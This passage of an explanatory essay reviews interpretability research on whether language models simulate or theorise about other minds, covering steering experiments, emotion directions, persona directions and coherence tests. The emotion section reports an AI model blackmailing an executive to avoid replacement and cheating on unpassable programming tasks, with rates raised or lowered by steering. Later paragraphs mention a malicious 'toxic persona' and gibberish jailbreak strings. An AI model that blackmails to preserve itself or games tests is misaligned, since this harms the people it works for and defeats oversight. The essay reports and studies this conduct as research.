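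The predictor has less freedom if he must also predict what happens along the way. Suppose he has to give the clerk's running total after each answer. He can no longer stop early, and he has to keep track of the total somehow. The same was true of Frank once the café raised the price after his second beer.

Researchers usually require chess predictors to give only the move, which doesn't determine how the predictor arrives at it. The chess predictor Allie also learned to predict how long players think, which depends partly on how they choose the move. Language models have to predict much more of the process when people write out their reasoning, because training then penalises errors at every written step. To predict such text well in unfamiliar cases, a model has to track something like the author's reasoning, provided that she actually reasoned in the steps she wrote down. If the text gives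 only her decision, and her decisions are mostly routine, a rule of thumb may predict them accurately enough.

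## What language models compute when they represent other minds

To find out how a language model reaches its predictions, researchers can record every number the network computes, change some of them, and see how the text changes.

According to simulation theory, people predict others' decisions with the same mechanism they use to make their own. A chatbot's closest equivalent to its own decisions is what it writes as the Assistant. To test for simulation, researchers could check whether the network uses the same internal representations when it speaks as the Assistant and when it represents someone else. They could then change those representations and see whether this alters both what the Assistant does and what the network predicts about other people.

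For each token, a network computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. Researchers look for a "direction" in this list, a pattern of higher and lower numbers that goes with one idea, such as fear. They can measure how strongly the pattern is present, and they can "steer" the network by adding some of the pattern while it generates text.

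### Whether models represent beliefs at all

The test only makes sense if models represent what people believe, and their answers to false-belief tasks don't settle whether they do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review this evidence in *Understanding Large Language Models*. GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written tasks as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed some standard tasks so that nobody in them had a false belief. In one original, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 got many of the originals right but failed to recognise that the belief was different in the altered versions.

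This looks like the crude rule that some children seem to use to pass the two-box test. Pi and colleagues suggested in 2025 that many of the errors came from a poor grasp of the physical world, since a model that learns only from text has no experience of looking into a transparent bag. When they spelled out what such details implied, many of the errors disappeared. A model that needs this help could still be good at inferring beliefs from information about who has seen what.

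Studies of models' internal states support the more generous reading. *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind* (Aoki and Kawahara, 2025) cites three studies that found information about beliefs in those states, especially about how a false belief differs from the facts. In one of them, Zhu and others also changed this information, and the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed with it, according to *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026).

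So some models keep a record of what Maxi believes and use it. But both camps would expect this, because a predictor needs such a record however it works out the belief.

### Noor's oat milk

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced SimToM, a two-stage method, inspired by simulation theory, that prompts a model to take someone's perspective. But the model might do something else without such a prompt.

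Aoki and Kawahara looked for perspective-taking that the prompt didn't request. They used two openly available models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. Does Noor believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk? Llama answered 198 of 200 such questions correctly and Qwen 196.

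Aoki and Kawahara then had another model rewrite each story from the character's point of view. In the new version, *you* are the barista and have filled a pitcher with oat milk. The story leaves out the swap, because Noor doesn't know about it. They reasoned that if a network simulates Noor, its internal state while it reads about her should contain the state it would be in if it were in her place. They tested this in four steps:

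1. They recorded the network's state at the end of each Noor story and each matching "you" story. Using four fifths of the stories, they fitted a formula that converts the first state into the second.
2. They took the remaining stories, about 40 for each model, and changed the network's state in the Noor version. They chose the change so that the formula would now give the state from a different "you" story, in which you watch your coworker make the swap.
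3. They checked whether the network now answered that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk.
4. As a control, they repeated the change using the "you" story without the swap. This should leave the answer alone, since in that story you still believe it is oat milk.

Their measure is the share of answers that flipped in step 3 minus the share that flipped in step 4. The measure would be 1 if simulation fully explained the models' answers. The highest value was 0.23 for Llama (about nine extra flips in 40 stories) and 0.20 for Qwen (about eight). Both came from the 75th of 80 layers.

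Aoki and Kawahara conclude only that simulation theory "may partially explain" how the models do these tasks. They suggest that the models may also use rules of thumb, and that the paper's linear formula may miss more complicated relations between the two states.

There are two more reasons for caution. Aoki and Kawahara tried 16 layers and 11 strengths of intervention, so each model's highest value is the best of 176 results, most of them close to zero and some negative. More importantly, the correct answer is oat milk in both the Noor story and the "you" story that the formula learned to match with it, so the formula might carry over little more than the answer. Changing the answer in one of the last layers could flip the network's output without changing anything about perspective. Aoki and Kawahara averaged out whether the correct answer was option a or option b, but this doesn't remove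 which milk it was.

The intervention also changes only the answer about Noor. To complete the test, someone would have to make the same change when the question is about "you" and see whether that answer also flips.

### Emotions learned from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to the full test with emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who feels that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the network's internal state over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The "desperate" direction therefore comes entirely from characters in stories.

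These directions follow the meaning of a text, not just its emotional words. In one example, a user writes that she feels great because Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken away her pain, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in her message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction increased in the later layers. The user isn't frightened, so the network wasn't copying her mood.

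The directions also affect what the Assistant does. In one test, the Assistant works for a company and learns from emails that another AI will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a little of the "desperate" direction, the rate rose to 72%, and when they subtracted the same amount, it fell to zero.

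In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the Assistant programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The Assistant cheated in about 5% of runs when they removed the "desperate" direction and in about 70% when they added it. In one run they describe, adding the direction led the Assistant to cheat even though nothing in the text sounded desperate.

This is good evidence that a network uses some of the same representations for characters in stories and for the Assistant. In a conversation, it also has to distinguish between two speakers' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had different emotions, and found the directions for each speaker's emotions separately.

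The direction for a speaker's fear was much the same whether the human or the Assistant was speaking. But it was nearly at right angles to the direction for the other person's fear, so you can infer very little about the strength of one from the strength of the other. The same pattern appeared with "Person 1" and "Person 2" in place of the human and the Assistant.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude has one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for whoever isn't, with the emotions arranged in much the same way in both. These sets are shared between characters, and the researchers found no special set for the Assistant, though they can't rule one out.

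The network represents the speaker's fear and the listener's fear with separate directions, which looks more like keeping a record about the other person than simulating them. A simulation theorist might have expected one direction for both, since the theory holds that a person uses her own fear to recognise someone else's. The separation could also keep the listener's fear out of the network's replies, because a network that used one direction for both might write a frightened reply to every frightened user. The directions for the other person also seem to include something about how the speaker might react, so they aren't simply a second copy of the speaker's. The two sets overlap in one respect and differ in another, as felt and observed pain do in the brain.

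### The word "anger" and being angry

Even a direction that the network uses for everyone may be only a concept. "Angry" is the same word in "I'm angry" and "she's angry", and a novelist can call any of her characters angry while feeling calm herself.

Unlike dictionary entries, these directions affect behaviour, and the effect can resemble that of human anger. A small amount of the "angry" direction led to more blackmail, while a large amount led the Assistant to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. But the direction could have these effects by specifying what to portray, just as the stage direction "furiously" changes everything an actor does in a scene.

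In the example of Frank's beers, changing a number can change the prediction of both the program that follows his steps and the formula that doesn't. Similarly, steering shows that the outcome depends on a direction, but not how the network produces that outcome. To show that the network goes through anything like a person's anger, researchers would have to trace the steps between the insult and the reply and compare them with the steps in people.

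The computation researchers have found in Claude so far doesn't look much like human anger. An angry person usually stays angry for a while, whatever she is talking about. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in Claude. The directions in its activations that represent emotions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. In sentences about a calm person and someone who felt differently, the direction for the calm person's emotion grew stronger in the later layers each time the text returned to her. The network seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it becomes relevant, using what it computed earlier in the text.

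They also searched directly for a lasting state by training a formula to read characters' emotions in dialogues where the characters sometimes hid them. The formula picked the right one of 15 hidden emotions 76% of the time. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so they concluded it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

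*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these results with emotions in people and animals, which reorganise what the creature attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do. Claude's directions change the output without reorganising these things. The paper also notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas each of Claude's has a single consistent one.

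The first objection is stronger. The second may partly reflect the method, because averaging over 1,200 stories gives one direction per emotion even if the network's activity varies a lot between stories. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude's "functional emotions" may work quite differently from human ones and don't imply that Claude feels anything.

### Character traits in the Assistant

Marks and colleagues cite similar evidence about character traits to support their view that the Assistant is one of the network's personas. In 2024, Templeton and others found patterns in a network's activity that were strong when the network processed text about people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding one of these patterns to the network's state made the Assistant show the corresponding trait.

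Wang and others looked inside versions of GPT-4o that had turned malicious after learning to write insecure code, and found a pattern they call the "toxic persona". The misbehaviour got worse when they strengthened this pattern and was suppressed when they weakened it. The pattern is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. These findings are stronger evidence for Marks and colleagues' explanation of the malicious models than the behaviour alone.

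The Assistant's character as a whole also seems to come from earlier training. Lu and others found a direction with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. A model steered toward the other end seems to stop identifying itself as an AI. The same direction exists in networks not yet trained as assistants, where it appears to represent people who resemble an assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model away from the Assistant's usual position without steering, and it then behaves less like the Assistant.

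This is the reverse of the reuse that simulation theory describes, because these networks first learned to predict people and the Assistant draws on what they learned.

Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence may make reuse look more common than it is. Researchers can only study the patterns they can interpret, and patterns that come from human characters may be easier to interpret than ones a network develops during its later training.

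They also discuss behaviour that hardly fits any human character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Researchers have also used automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models agree to harmful requests.

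Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network portraying the Assistant badly. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too, but the author is still trying to portray a chemist. This explanation is plausible for the arithmetic. But if humanlike behaviour supports the account and unhumanlike behaviour counts as a poor portrayal, very little could refute it. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message in the digits, would count against it.

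### Predictions that don't fit together

People who understand how beliefs and desires lead to actions can use that knowledge both to predict what someone will do and to infer what he believes or wants from what he does. If you expect someone who dislikes apples to walk past a box of apples, then seeing him walk past should make you suspect that he dislikes them. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's answers fit together in this way. The test compares the model's answers only with one another, so it doesn't require the model to think about people as we do.

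In their story, John stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. John has beliefs about what is in them, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. There are 9 ways to fill the containers, 9 combinations of beliefs and 3 combinations of likes and dislikes, which makes 243 cases. For each case, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container John would go to. In separate questions, they told it where he went and asked what he likes, what he believes, or both.

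Suppose John believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. GPT-4o might give a 95% chance that he walks to the basket if he likes only oranges, 10% if he likes both fruits, and 5% if he likes only apples. If all three preferences were equally likely beforehand and he does walk to the basket, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.86, that he likes only oranges. A coherent predictor should give roughly this probability when asked what he likes.

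GPT-4o's answers did not correlate positively with the answers its own predictions implied. Muchovej and colleagues then tried a second story with the same logical structure, in which a man at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The table gives the results for this story. The last column uses an easier test, which counts an inference as valid if GPT-4o, given that inference, would have predicted what the man did.

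| What GPT-4o inferred | Correlation with what its predictions implied | Valid inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 0.57 | 83.5% |
| Beliefs | 0.03 | 81.1% |
| Both together | 0.13 | 88.9% |

The easier test is lenient because it has only two possible actions, and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to each. GPT-4o's answers to the two stories were also only weakly related, although the problems were logically the same. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a theory of mind, which they define as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.

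The result counts against simulation as much as against theory. A simulator's explanations should also match her predictions, because she tests each explanation by predicting from it. GPT-4o seems to have used different methods to answer the explanation and prediction questions.

However, the title overstates the result, since the correlation of 0.57 for desires is well above zero. The experiment also tested only one model, from May 2024, which had to answer in a fixed format without first reasoning in writing. Muchovej and colleagues did not give people the same 243 cases, so we don't know how coherent human answers would have been. A network might also represent Noor's beliefs accurately without having a general model of how beliefs and desires combine.

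### Predicting a partner and not acting on it

A person who knows that her opponent always plays rock will play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that some language models predict rock but don't respond with paper. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind.

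Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages 0 points per round. They also prompted each model to predict the opponent's next move.

Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves correctly, but its own play fell 0.97 points per round short of the best possible, which was no better than choosing at random. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have fallen short by only 0.05. Mixtral, the best player among the language models in this first experiment, fell short by 0.54. A simple program that counted the opponent's past moves predicted 97.4% of its moves correctly and fell short by 0.08.

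The counting program can predict rock after fifty rocks without any concept of a mind, so the models' accuracy is no evidence that they simulated the opponent or had a theory about him. The gap between their predictions and their play is more informative. Simulation and theory are both supposed to give a person knowledge she can act on at once, but the predictions these models made when prompted had almost no influence on the moves they chose.

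The models in this experiment are old, and Riemer and colleagues report that the newer Llama-3 did better. Later training may help connect predicting an opponent with playing well against him. At all three sizes of Llama-2, the version tuned for conversation was slightly worse than the original at predicting the opponent and slightly better at playing against him. The improvement in play at each size was small enough to be due to chance. Riemer and colleagues find this pattern intuitive because such tuning puts more weight on making decisions and moves a model away from its original task of predicting what comes next.
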